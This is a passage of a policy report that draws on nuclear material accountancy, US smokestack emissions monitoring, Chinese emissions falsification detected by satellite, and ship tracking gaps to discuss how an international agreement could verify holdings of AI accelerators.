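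The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. It also limits detection time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American non-proliferation think tank NPEC, defines this as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the limits as one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA may relax them for a state with an Additional Protocol once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

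A plant with the design capacity of the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the fuel is 1% plutonium, the plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurements of that flow are uncertain by 1%, the standard error of the annual balance is 80 kg. An inspectorate that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm sets its alarm 1.645 standard errors above zero, at 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 263 kg in total.

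That is 33 times the significant quantity. According to Lyman, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, which implies a slightly smaller flow of plutonium. If somebody took exactly 8 kg over the year, the annual test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing had been taken.

### What monthly balances change

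In one month the same plant processes about 667 kg, so a 1% error in measuring the flow is 6.7 kg. If that were the only error, the inspectorate could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg.

Each balance also includes errors from measuring the stock inside the plant at the start and end of the period. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a model plant, somewhat larger than Rokkasho, with 525 kg of plutonium in its process tanks. The last column of the table below assumes a stock of 500 kg, with independent 1% errors in the opening and closing measurements.

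| Balance closed | Plutonium processed between balances | Sudden loss detectable, flow errors only | Sudden loss detectable, stock errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8,000 kg | 263 kg | 264 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 22 kg | 32 kg |
| Every ten days | 219 kg | 7 kg | 24 kg |

Monthly balances greatly improve detection of sudden losses, and ten-day balances add little more. Shortening the period reduces the flow errors but not the stock errors, so under these assumptions even hourly balances could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 23 kg.

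Frequent tests also raise more false alarms, and a compute feed would have the same problem. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. To bring that yearly risk back to 5%, the inspectorate would have to raise its monthly alarm level, which would increase the 22 kg in the table to about 28 kg.

### Slow losses

A thief who took 22 kg in equal monthly portions would add less than 2 kg to each balance, far below the alarm level. Statisticians therefore designed sequential tests, which combine the evidence from a series of balances. One of the best known is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, in the form that the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The inspector divides each month's MUF by its standard error to get a score *x*, and keeps a running total *S*:

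*S*(this month) = max(0, *S*(last month) + *x* − *k*)

The allowance *k* removes small, ordinary fluctuations. The total *S* never drops below zero, so months of favourable errors cannot hide a later loss. The inspector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4, and the scores for six months are 0.3, −0.8, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.6. None reaches the single-month alarm level of 1.645. The running total goes 0, 0, 1.0, 1.9, 3.0 and 4.1, so Page's test raises an alarm in the sixth month.

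Near-real-time accounting can use many different statistical tests. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) describes a computer program with four. Two test the balances themselves, and the other two, including a CUSUM with Page's limits, test the difference between each balance and the value predicted from earlier ones. *Statistical methods detecting loss materials using NRTA data* (1995) compared eight sequential tests on simulated Rokkasho balances under various loss patterns, because a test that works well for one pattern may work badly for another.

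No test of this kind can remove the yearly limit, because the twelve monthly balances add up to exactly the annual balance. The closing stock for January is the opening stock for February, so the stocks in between cancel when an inspector adds up the months. The annual balance still has a standard error of 80 kg if the 1% error is a constant bias, such as when a badly calibrated instrument reads slightly high every month. A constant theft would produce the same series of numbers as a constant bias. If a thief took 22 kg in equal portions, the test of the yearly total would raise an alarm about 9% of the time.

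In a 1981 article, the mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus and the statistician John Jaech examined whether subdividing material balances improves detection. They assumed that the diverter picks the pattern of theft that is hardest to find and that the inspector's false alarm rate is fixed over the whole year. Under those conditions, no test on the subdivided balances is more likely to detect a theft by the end of the year than a simple test of the yearly total. More frequent balances can reveal a theft sooner, and they help when a diverter has to act quickly, but they do not make the inspectorate more likely to detect a loss spread carefully over the year.

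Experts from Germany, Japan, the United States, Euratom and the IAEA concluded at Gupta's workshop, to which both Avenhaus and Jaech contributed, that NRTA was better than conventional accountancy both in speed and in the amounts it could detect. This is compatible with the 1981 result because they tested specific loss patterns, while that result concerns the worst pattern a diverter could choose. They also worked mainly with simulated data and assumed that the roughly 30 kg of plutonium outside the tanks, in columns, evaporators and pipes, stayed constant or varied by no more than 10%. They acknowledged that sensitivity would fall if it varied more.

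### Tokai and the MOX plants

Japan's Tokai Reprocessing Plant, which could handle about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, was the main testing ground. *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, 1981) reported an early conclusion that near-real-time accounting would meet the IAEA's quantity and timeliness goals there. A full-scale field test ran from September to December 1985, and the Japanese paper *An NRTA data processing system* judged that the software it described could provide sufficient information under real conditions.

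Sources give different dates for when NRTA came into regular use, partly because they refer to different plants and software. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) dates its adoption at the Tokai reprocessing plant to 1991, thirteen years after studies there began. An IAEA paper, *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, gives late 1990, probably for the same plant. *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* (Richet, Norman and colleagues) puts the start at the Japanese MOX plants in the mid-1990s. It also reports that the IAEA rewrote the software in 1999, allowing more complex calculations for Tokai. That probably explains why *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014) lists the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, a MOX plant on the Tokai site, under 1999 and the reprocessing plant under 2000. Two smaller plutonium plants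 on the site followed in 2007 and 2014.

At the reprocessing plant, inspectors worked in three shifts whenever the plant ran, and the operator declared its stock once a month. Both sides had to agree on a cut-off time and establish where all the plutonium was at that moment, while it was still flowing. Ehinger and Johnson say that operators tried to have as much as possible in calibrated tanks at the cut-off, where pressure gauges and samples could measure it. What remained in pumps and pipes had to be estimated. Near-real-time accounting (NRTA) made the monthly evaluation of material unaccounted for (MUF) more timely, but the software was awkward to use and its results needed regular interpretation. The biggest problem was that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to tell whether a MUF is large or small.

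In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it had supposedly received, a gap of nearly 3% of everything it had handled since 1977. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know such precise figures. Monthly balances of the process area could not have prevented this discrepancy, because it arose between the plutonium content calculated for the reactors' spent fuel and the plant's first measurement.

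The MOX plant, which opened in 1988, had a different problem. Powder collected in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, and by 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of 8 kg. It asked the operator to cut open the cabinets, and the operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. More frequent balances could have shown the MUF growing, but the operator had to open the cabinets to find out where the plutonium was.

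### Rokkasho

The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, before the plant existed, and began applying safeguards there on 31 March 2006. A 1995 plan, *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods for the Rokkasho Reprocessing*, called for monthly balances. But the automated sampling system could not draw enough samples from different tanks at once for a monthly balance, so the IAEA moved to smaller checks about every ten days.

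According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Instruments measure the level, density and temperature of solutions in the tanks, and an on-site laboratory analyses samples so they don't have to be shipped to Austria. Plutonium moves continuously through the extraction columns and the evaporator, so the operator built scale models of this equipment and used them to develop formulas for estimating its contents.

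Even so, Ehinger and Johnson write that experts had always recognised that the measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity statistically. The IAEA therefore added checks that the plant was operating as declared, including short-notice visits, random samples and reviews of operating records. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, Frey, Bakel and colleagues also found a low probability of detecting an 8 kg loss at a plant of this size, even with the most optimistic NRTA methods in use. The probability was particularly low at the start of the process, where the accounts rely on reactor calculations.

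How near-real-time accounting would perform at Rokkasho at full capacity is still unclear. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a 2019 paper from the operator and the French company Orano, still described the plant's operation as in the future.

### The leak at THORP

In Britain the accounting discrepancy was much larger than the statistical limits, but months passed before anyone acted. On 20 April 2005 a camera inspection at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, found that 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel had leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* cites the national safety regulator's report, which estimated that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). Earlier estimates were 19 tonnes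 and 190 kg. The leak had lasted at least eight months, and a pipe had broken completely in about mid-January 2005. Nobody was hurt, and the operator recovered the liquid from the cell.

The plant had three kinds of data that could have revealed the leak. The first came from samples of the liquid in the cell's sumps, the low points where a leak would collect. Staff were supposed to take them every three months, but took only one from the main sump between November 2003 and April 2005. That sample, from August 2004, contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. Samples from elsewhere in the cell during the next two quarters also contained uranium. Teams disagreed about who was responsible for the results, and some staff had not been trained to use the software for reading them.

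The sump also had a level gauge with an alarm. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), which summarises the operator's own inquiry, the gauge produced more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated two of them. The gauge still showed a normal level when the camera found the liquid. The inquiry attributed the false reading to a wrongly set air supply, but Livens and Bodel report that a float had stuck and worked again after somebody tapped the tube.

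Accountancy eventually exposed the leak. The plant compared the amount of fuel that customers had shipped with the amount measured in its first accountancy tank. A small discrepancy in July and August 2004, just outside the normal range, did not concern the accounting staff. When a large one appeared in March 2005, they took it for an error in a complicated calculation. A second calculation in April confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, and managers then ordered the camera inspection. Slow accounting caused part of the delay, since results could take more than a month after each batch of fuel. The rest came from a belief, from operators up to managers, that a new plant with welded pipes could not leak. An earlier leak in 1998 had led to 28 recommendations, but nobody kept a formal record of whether the plant had carried them out.

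THORP was supposed to have NRTA already. In 2001 officials from its operator and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had called the system "fully operational". After the leak, the operator's review said that the plant's accountancy was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff, but NRTA may have been working at the plant's later stages. The broken pipe led into the tank where the plant first measured its plutonium, so the missing liquid never entered the accounts of those stages, and NRTA there would not have shown a loss.

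### Chips are items

Reprocessing plants also handle countable objects. A spent fuel assembly is a single item with an identification number until the shears cut it up. At Rokkasho, twelve cameras watch the storage ponds from above, detectors register each assembly that passes, and other cameras can read its number before shearing. According to the IAEA paper on timeliness, checking such static stores is relatively simple compared with checking the parts of a plant where material flows.

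An accelerator can be counted as a single item throughout its working life. If a data center starts the month with 100,000 accelerators, receives 20,000 and ships 5,000, it should hold 115,000. If inspectors find 114,900, 100 are missing, however many passed through the data center. Stealing slowly doesn't help a thief either, because removing ten a week adds ten serial numbers to the missing list each week, and there is no growing measurement error to hide them.

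Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of scanning every one. If 1% of the 115,000 entries are false, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only 0.1% are false, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors also need physical access to the machines, and the chips need serial numbers that are hard to copy.

An inspectorate that estimated the number of chips from electricity use would face the same kind of measurement error as with bulk plutonium. A 1% error in the estimate for a hall of 100,000 accelerators is 1,000 chips, and a constant bias in the meter would look like a constant diversion. Chips in transit, in repair or in storage as spares would be hard to account for, as plutonium in pipes is. Operators would also need a common cut-off time, or a chip sold on the last day of the month might appear in two inventories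 or in none.

Like a daily upload, a balance covers only the data halls in the records, so a state with an undeclared site could still show zero material unaccounted for (MUF) at its declared ones. The nuclear system has the same weakness. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the Additional Protocol would not let the agency find every undeclared activity.

Negotiators would also have to choose a significant quantity for compute. The 8 kg figure for plutonium comes from the physics of a bomb, and no comparable constant exists for accelerators. The number of missing chips that would matter depends on their type and on how long a developer would need to train a dangerous model with them. That training time could also set the detection time. Negotiators would need a rule naming who must investigate a discrepancy and by what date. At the Tokai MOX plant, the IAEA could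 not get the gloveboxes opened until the dispute became public, and at THORP, staff treated the missing uranium as an arithmetic error.

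## Why does automated smokestack reporting work in the United States, and when has it failed elsewhere?

Automatic instruments in the smokestacks of American coal-fired power plants measure sulfur dioxide (SO2) every hour, and each plant sends the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. EPA's own figures suggest that the system works well. This is due partly to the instruments and partly to rules that make it expensive to lose data and risky to falsify them. Chinese power plants began uploading similar readings every hour, much more often than American plants report, but satellite measurements did not support the emissions reductions that some of them claimed.

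### Why trading needed measured tons

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide (SO2), which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to create the Acid Rain Program, which caps total SO2 emissions from power plants in the 48 contiguous states. It covers fossil-fuel plants with a generator larger than 25 megawatts. EPA divides the cap into tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of SO2. At the end of each year, EPA compares each plant's emissions with its allowances. A plant without enough allowances pays a penalty and gives up future ones to cover the shortfall.

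Emissions trading works only if the reported cuts are real. A plant that cuts its emissions by 1,000 tons can sell 1,000 allowances, and the buyer can then emit 1,000 tons more. If the seller's cut existed only on paper, total emissions would rise. A ton from one source has to equal a ton from any other, according to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009). Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from January 1993, requires an emissions figure for every hour in which a plant runs, including start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns.

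### From the stack to the quarterly file

A continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS) combines a gas analyser, which measures the concentration of SO2 in the stack, with a gas flow meter. Software multiplies the two readings to get the mass of SO2. Coal-fired plants have to use these systems. Plants that burn oil or gas can usually measure their fuel instead and calculate the SO2 from its sulfur content.

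The plant tests a new system before relying on it, and the regulator then has 120 days to approve or reject it. The plant also files a monitoring plan listing the make, model and serial number of each analyser. If the plant replaces an analyser, it must update the plan and repeat the tests.

Every day the plant feeds the analyser gas of known concentration. The reading can be off by at most 5% of the "span value", roughly the highest concentration the plant expects to measure. If the analyser fails, its data do not count until the plant has fixed it. Every quarter the plant checks the analyser at three different concentrations. Software also compares the flow of gas up the stack with the plant's output of electricity or steam. If the flow looks too small for that output, the flow meter is probably wrong.

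Once or twice a year there is a harder test, the relative accuracy test audit. Testers put a second set of instruments in the stack and measure the same gas at the same time by a method that EPA prescribes. Suppose the testers' readings average 400 parts per million (ppm) and the plant's monitor averages 380. The difference is 20 ppm. The rule adds a margin for scatter between test runs, say 8 ppm, and divides the total by the testers' average:

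(20 + 8) / 400 = 7%

A monitor passes at 10% or below. At 7.5% or below, the plant has to repeat the test once a year instead of twice, so good maintenance saves money.

The test also corrects bias. The monitor in this example reads low by more than scatter can explain, so the plant has to multiply its later readings by 400/380, or about 1.05. The rule doesn't correct a monitor that reads high, so the plant must fix it or use up allowances for tons it never emitted. In plutonium accountancy, a constant bias looked the same as a constant theft. Bias is easier to find at a smokestack because somebody else can measure the same gas.

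The plant sends EPA an electronic file with its hourly emissions and operating data within 30 days of the end of each quarter. EPA's software checks the file before submission and lists any errors. As with the IAEA's Protocol Reporter, the plant can submit the file anyway to meet a deadline, but a critical error keeps the data out of EPA's official database until an EPA analyst has resolved it with the plant.

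Plants therefore measure emissions continuously but report them quarterly, so a reading from 1 January may not reach EPA until 30 April. That would be slow for a fast-growing stock of accelerators, but it does little harm with SO2 because compliance depends on the annual total, and quarterly files let EPA and the plants resolve problems before the year ends.

Each plant must name a designated representative, who is responsible for its compliance and certifies to EPA that its data are complete and accurate. A machine produces the figures, but a representative who knowingly certifies false data commits a crime under US law and can go to prison. This resembles state attestation, except that the signer is subject to the same country's courts as the agency that receives the data.

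EPA also searches the files for problems such as repeated calibration failures, long outages or a leaking probe, and uses the results to choose which plants to examine more closely. EPA (2023) set out a procedure for auditing a plant from the office, in which auditors contact the plant, invite the state's monitoring specialist to join and send follow-up questions. State and local agencies make most of the site visits. On the most thorough visits, they run an accuracy test themselves, although some agencies lack the equipment. Other checks cover the competence of the testers and the quality of the calibration gases, since a badly labelled gas cylinder could make a faulty monitor look accurate.

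### Why a gap does not pay

Part 75 requires a plant to fill in data for any hour its monitor misses, because if missing hours counted as zero, every broken monitor would save the plant money. The plant may use an approved backup monitor or EPA's test method, but many plants have no backup and the test method is expensive. If the plant uses neither, its software inserts substitute data, a value that the rule prescribes.

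That value depends on the length of the gap and on monitor availability, which is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a full year) for which it has valid data. The tiers below come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the online text of the regulation as of August 2026.

A hypothetical coal-fired unit runs all year with a steady gas flow and normally emits 2 tons of SO2 an hour at 400 ppm. Over its last 720 hours of valid data, 90% of the readings were at or below 460 ppm, 95% were at or below 480 ppm, and the highest was 560 ppm. Its fuel could produce at most 1,000 ppm. The monitor then fails for 48 hours, during which the unit actually emits 96 tons.

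| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour | Concentration | Tons reported | Excess over true emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 460 ppm | 110 | 14 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 480 ppm | 115 | 19 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 560 ppm | 134 | 38 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 1,000 ppm | 240 | 144 |

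The unit needs an allowance for every ton in the fourth column. In the top two tiers, the rule uses the higher of the percentile and the average of the hours just before and after the gap.

The rules are more lenient for short gaps. A plant with at least 95% availability can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours just before and after it, so an ordinary breakdown costs the plant almost nothing. For plants between 90% and 95%, the limit is eight hours.

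The software recalculates availability for each missing hour, so a long outage falls into progressively lower tiers. A unit that ran all year with a perfect record would drop below 95% availability after about 18 days without a monitor, 90% after 37 and 80% after 73.

A dishonest plant could still gain by stopping its monitor while it burned unusually dirty coal, if its real emissions exceeded the substitute value. This would work best in short gaps, because the software calculates their substitute values only from the hours on either side. But a plant that runs all year can miss only 438 hours of data before harsher values apply. If it has a scrubber, which removes SO2 from the gas, it must also show from operating records that the scrubber was working during the gap. Otherwise it must report the maximum potential concentration for every missing hour.

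The rule puts the burden of a gap in the data on the party that controls the instrument, so EPA does not have to prove that somebody switched off the monitor on purpose, which would often be impossible. Intent is also hard to prove in ship tracking, since a silent transponder may be broken or the crew may have turned it off.

### How good are the American data?

Plants rarely need substitute values. According to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024), more than 99% of the hourly values from continuous monitors in 2023 were measurements that met the quality requirements, and the rest were calculated. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* reports that a large majority of monitoring systems produced valid data for more than 99% of operating hours between 2015 and 2020, and that accuracy test results from 2017 to 2021 were better than the rule required and either stayed constant or improved.

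The heaviest monitoring falls on the plants that emit the most. In 2023 only 16.4% of units under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, a later program that also uses Part 75, measured SO2 with continuous monitors. These included every coal-fired unit, and they accounted for 99% of the SO2. A compute agreement could probably concentrate its monitoring in the same way, because a few companies own most of the world's accelerators.

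SO2 emissions from plants in the Acid Rain Program also fell 94% between 1990 and 2021, to 936,000 tons, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). This is weaker evidence that the monitors work, because EPA also credits trends in the power industry for the drop, and emissions could have fallen without accurate measurement. The figures on accuracy and availability are limited too, because EPA calculated them from data and test results that the plants submitted, so a plant that cheated on its own tests would look good in them.

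The monitoring rule seems to have changed little recently. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (September 2025) still describes the January 2008 revisions as the latest, though EPA also amended the checks on calibration gases and testers in 2011.

EPA dropped a continuous monitoring requirement in 2026, under a different rule. National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026) reports that from 27 April, coal- and oil-fired plants no longer had to use continuous monitors to show they met the limit on particulates, or fine dust. They could go back to quarterly tests or to tracking how well their dust filters worked. EPA called the monitors an unnecessary expense, since up to two-thirds of owners would have paid more for them than for the alternatives. This rule limits dust per unit of fuel energy and doesn't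 require a count of tradable tons, so hourly figures are less necessary.

### What satellites showed in China

In 2007, China required certain plants, mainly heavy polluters, to install continuous monitors. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites, one for each province. The Chinese system was faster than the American one and open to the public from the start.

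A tighter SO2 standard then tested China's reporting system. On 1 July 2014, the limit on SO2 concentration in the stacks of existing coal-fired plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country. In 47 heavily polluted and populous cities, which the government called "key regions", the new limit was 50. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared what the plants reported with readings from a NASA satellite instrument that measures SO2 in the air below it.

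They collected monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. Reported concentrations across these plants fell by about 14% after the deadline. For the satellite comparison, they averaged the readings within 35 km of each plant. Because the satellite also picks up SO2 from neighbouring plants, they used only 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 km. They adjusted for season, weather, and differences between plants in each year.

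The table gives the estimated changes in log points. These are close to percentages for small changes but overstate larger falls, so a fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

| Isolated plants | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | −37 | −18 |
| Regions with the 200 limit | −33 | −21 |
| Key regions, with the 50 limit | −51 | 0 |

In regions with the milder limit, satellite data confirmed that emissions had fallen. The satellite readings fell by less than the plants' reported emissions, as expected given that some of the SO2 came from other sources. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two measures fell by almost the same amount in these regions, about 27 log points each. In the key regions, where the plants reported the largest cuts, satellite data showed no drop.

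The result for the key regions uses 190 monthly observations, which implies only seven or eight plants if each supplied the average number of months. The margin of error on the satellite estimate is wide, from a fall of about 19 log points to a rise of about 20. But if the satellite data had tracked the plants' readings as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 33 log points, well outside that range. The estimate from the plants' own readings is also imprecise, so the real mismatch could be smaller.

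Falsification is one explanation. Another is that plants shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would make the reported figures correct but incomplete. Karplus and colleagues found no significant change in emissions reported by nearby factories, which makes it less likely that emissions from other polluters masked a real reduction. Dropping the winter months, when heating boilers run, did not change the result.

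They also looked at gaps in the data, which lasted 19 days on average and which firms attributed to faulty pollution controls. In the key regions after the deadline, plants reported much better compliance after a gap than before it. Elsewhere, readings before and after a gap were similar. Real repairs could explain the improvement, but so could someone adjusting the monitor. Under the American rule, a plant would have lost allowances for a 19-day gap, which could on its own have taken it below 95% availability.

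Many plants did report breaking the limit. In the key regions, the plants' own monitors showed the share of hours within the standard falling from 100% to about 50% after the deadline. Manipulation was therefore far from universal, as Karplus and colleagues conclude, though they suggest it may have increased where compliance was more costly or difficult.

A manager might have taken the risk partly because China historically punished plants less for falsifying data than for exceeding the standard. The regulations at first did not explain how to identify falsification. Earlier research had found that local environmental bureaus were not involved enough in testing new monitors and lacked the capacity for thorough inspections. The data end in July 2016, so they cannot show whether later enforcement solved these problems.

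### What the technology did and what the law did

Automation gave both countries hourly readings from thousands of stacks, which no team of visiting inspectors could have collected. It also made cheating easier to find, since software can check millions of readings for odd patterns and researchers can compare them with satellite data. But the Chinese plants reported faster than the American ones, so the more important differences were probably in enforcement. An American plant had to pass an independent accuracy test, pay for gaps in its data, and name a person who could go to prison for lying.

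Two countries are too few to prove this, and their incentives differed in other ways. Under cap-and-trade, each hidden ton saves an American plant the price of one allowance. A Chinese plant had to get below a fixed limit, so underreporting by a small amount could make a violation look like compliance. An agreement that set a fixed limit on the number of accelerators would similarly tempt a state just above the limit to underreport.

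Rival states could not simply copy American enforcement. An official who signed a false declaration would answer to their own government, which might have ordered the lie, and no court has automatic authority over both sides. Foreign testers could bring their own instruments into a data center only with the host's consent. EPA can deduct allowances from a plant because it runs the accounts, but an international body would have that power only if the states granted it in advance.

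Satellite comparison needs no such permission or cooperation. NASA's instrument measured the air over Chinese plants and revealed a mismatch that the plants' own data could not have shown. SO2 is unusually well suited to this method because plants release it into the air, while accelerators stay inside buildings.

The substitute-data rule would also be fairly easy to adopt, since states could agree beforehand on how to calculate the missing figures. If the feed from a hall built for 100,000 accelerators stopped, the inspectorate could count the hall as full until the feed resumed. But this would deter a state from interrupting the feed only if the count used up part of a quota. If the agreement required declarations without limiting compute, an inflated figure would not penalize the state, and some governments might even welcome it.

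## What happens when ships switch off their tracking devices?

Large ships and many fishing vessels carry devices that report their position automatically, and crews can turn many of these devices off. There is a long record of ships' signals going missing, and in most cases that researchers have examined, the cause was innocent. Fisheries regulators have made missing signals more informative by requiring constant reports and following up on interruptions, and researchers have compared ships' signals with satellite images. A compute inspectorate would need similar arrangements before it could conclude much from an interruption in reporting.

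### An open broadcast and a closed report

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that helps ships avoid collisions. It broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is moving and every few minutes at anchor. Other ships, coastal stations, satellites and anyone else with a receiver can pick up the signal.

SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires some ships to carry AIS. According to *AIS transponders*, a page by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, the requirement covers ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages, and all passenger ships. Crews must keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. The flag state, where a ship is registered, may also exempt certain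 ships.

AIS was not intended for public surveillance. In December 2004, when the requirement to carry it took full effect, an IMO committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the internet as a risk to ships and ports. Publication went ahead anyway, and researchers now buy billions of messages from satellite companies.

Vessel monitoring systems (VMS), by contrast, report to governments, which require fishing vessels to carry a device that sends their position to the authorities at set intervals. The US definition in the eCFR describes reports sent "to an authorized entity", so competitors and the public do not receive them. Governments rarely share the data with each other either.

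In the United States, the duty to carry VMS depends on the fishery. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Regional Vessel Monitoring Information*, commercial vessels with a permit for Gulf reef fish must report at least once an hour, day and night, even in port. Another US rule, published by FindLaw, also requires hourly reports and forbids anyone to disable or tamper with the device. Owners who want to power it down must apply for a documented exemption. A vessel also breaks this rule if it fishes outside its device's coverage area.

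The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) extended tracking to boats under 12 metres long, so that member states should be able to track all their fishing vessels, though they may exempt some small boats for a limited time. The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) began to apply on 10 January 2026, with later dates for some equipment and for small boats. The 2023 regulation also lets fishing crews switch off AIS under certain conditions when their safety or security is at risk.

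### Twelve hours of silence

At the THORP reprocessing plant, missing uranium went uninvestigated for months partly because nobody had a clear duty to act. Fisheries rules assign that duty. Under the EU's 2011 rules, which passed into British law as *General conditions for access to waters and resources*, a monitoring centre that receives no data from a vessel for 12 hours must notify the master or operator as soon as possible. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, the flag state must have the device checked and investigate whether somebody tampered with it.

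The British version of *General conditions for access to waters and resources* requires the master of a vessel with a broken tracking device to send its coordinates by other means every four hours. American power plants, by contrast, must fill gaps in their emissions records with a prescribed and often unfavourable number. The master's reports are harder to verify than the device's, but each gives a specific position, so a patrol aircraft or a satellite image could disprove a false one.

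The EU has since replaced the 2011 rules. Its 2023 regulation calls for monitoring centres to have automatic alerts, staff on call outside working hours, or both.

### Separating deliberate gaps from accidents

Public AIS data come with no such follow-up, so researchers have to infer why a signal stopped. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three possible causes: too many signals in crowded waters can overload the system, equipment on the ship or at the receiver may work badly, or the crew may have switched the transponder off.

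Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, built the first global dataset of suspected deliberate gaps in AIS transmission, using data from 2017 to 2019. They first excluded the gaps that were hardest to interpret. These included gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where traffic is dense and reception switches between coastal stations and satellites, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies over the day. They also excluded areas where satellites would normally receive 10 or fewer positions a day from each vessel.

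The remaining gaps then counted as suspected disabling if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it went silent. With reception that good, the signal was unlikely to drop out by chance.

Welch and colleagues tested the rule on labelled gaps from another satellite company. 86% of the gaps it flagged as deliberate actually were, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent gaps. They preferred limiting false accusations to finding every case. Their published scores imply that the rule found only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test.

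In the full data, the rule found 55,368 suspected events, involving 5,269 vessel identities and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study area. These events hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea. The upper figure, more than 4.9 million hours, counts long gaps in full, while the lower one counts at most two weeks of any gap. Tuna purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net, had the largest share of their time hidden, between 10.7% and 20.6%.

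Welch and colleagues then compared places where vessels had gone silent with places where they had fished while still transmitting. Vessels went silent more often where refrigerated cargo ships loitered. Fishing vessels can transfer their catch to these ships at sea, and some do so to launder illegal fish. Silence also peaked about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside it.

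Other ships seemed to have lawful reasons for going silent. Tuna purse seiners often did so near areas of pirate activity, and trawlers in the most productive waters, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. American trawlers off Alaska created one of the four main hot spots of silence, but US authorities could still track them through VMS. Another vessel switched off its own transponder but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed that it had transferred catch to a cargo ship, as both ships had permission to do.

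Crews can switch off a tracking device without hiding an offence, and frequent gaps in tracking can be mostly unintentional. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most of the hidden fishing activity in that region to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11 to 16% to deliberate disabling.

### Ships that were never in the data

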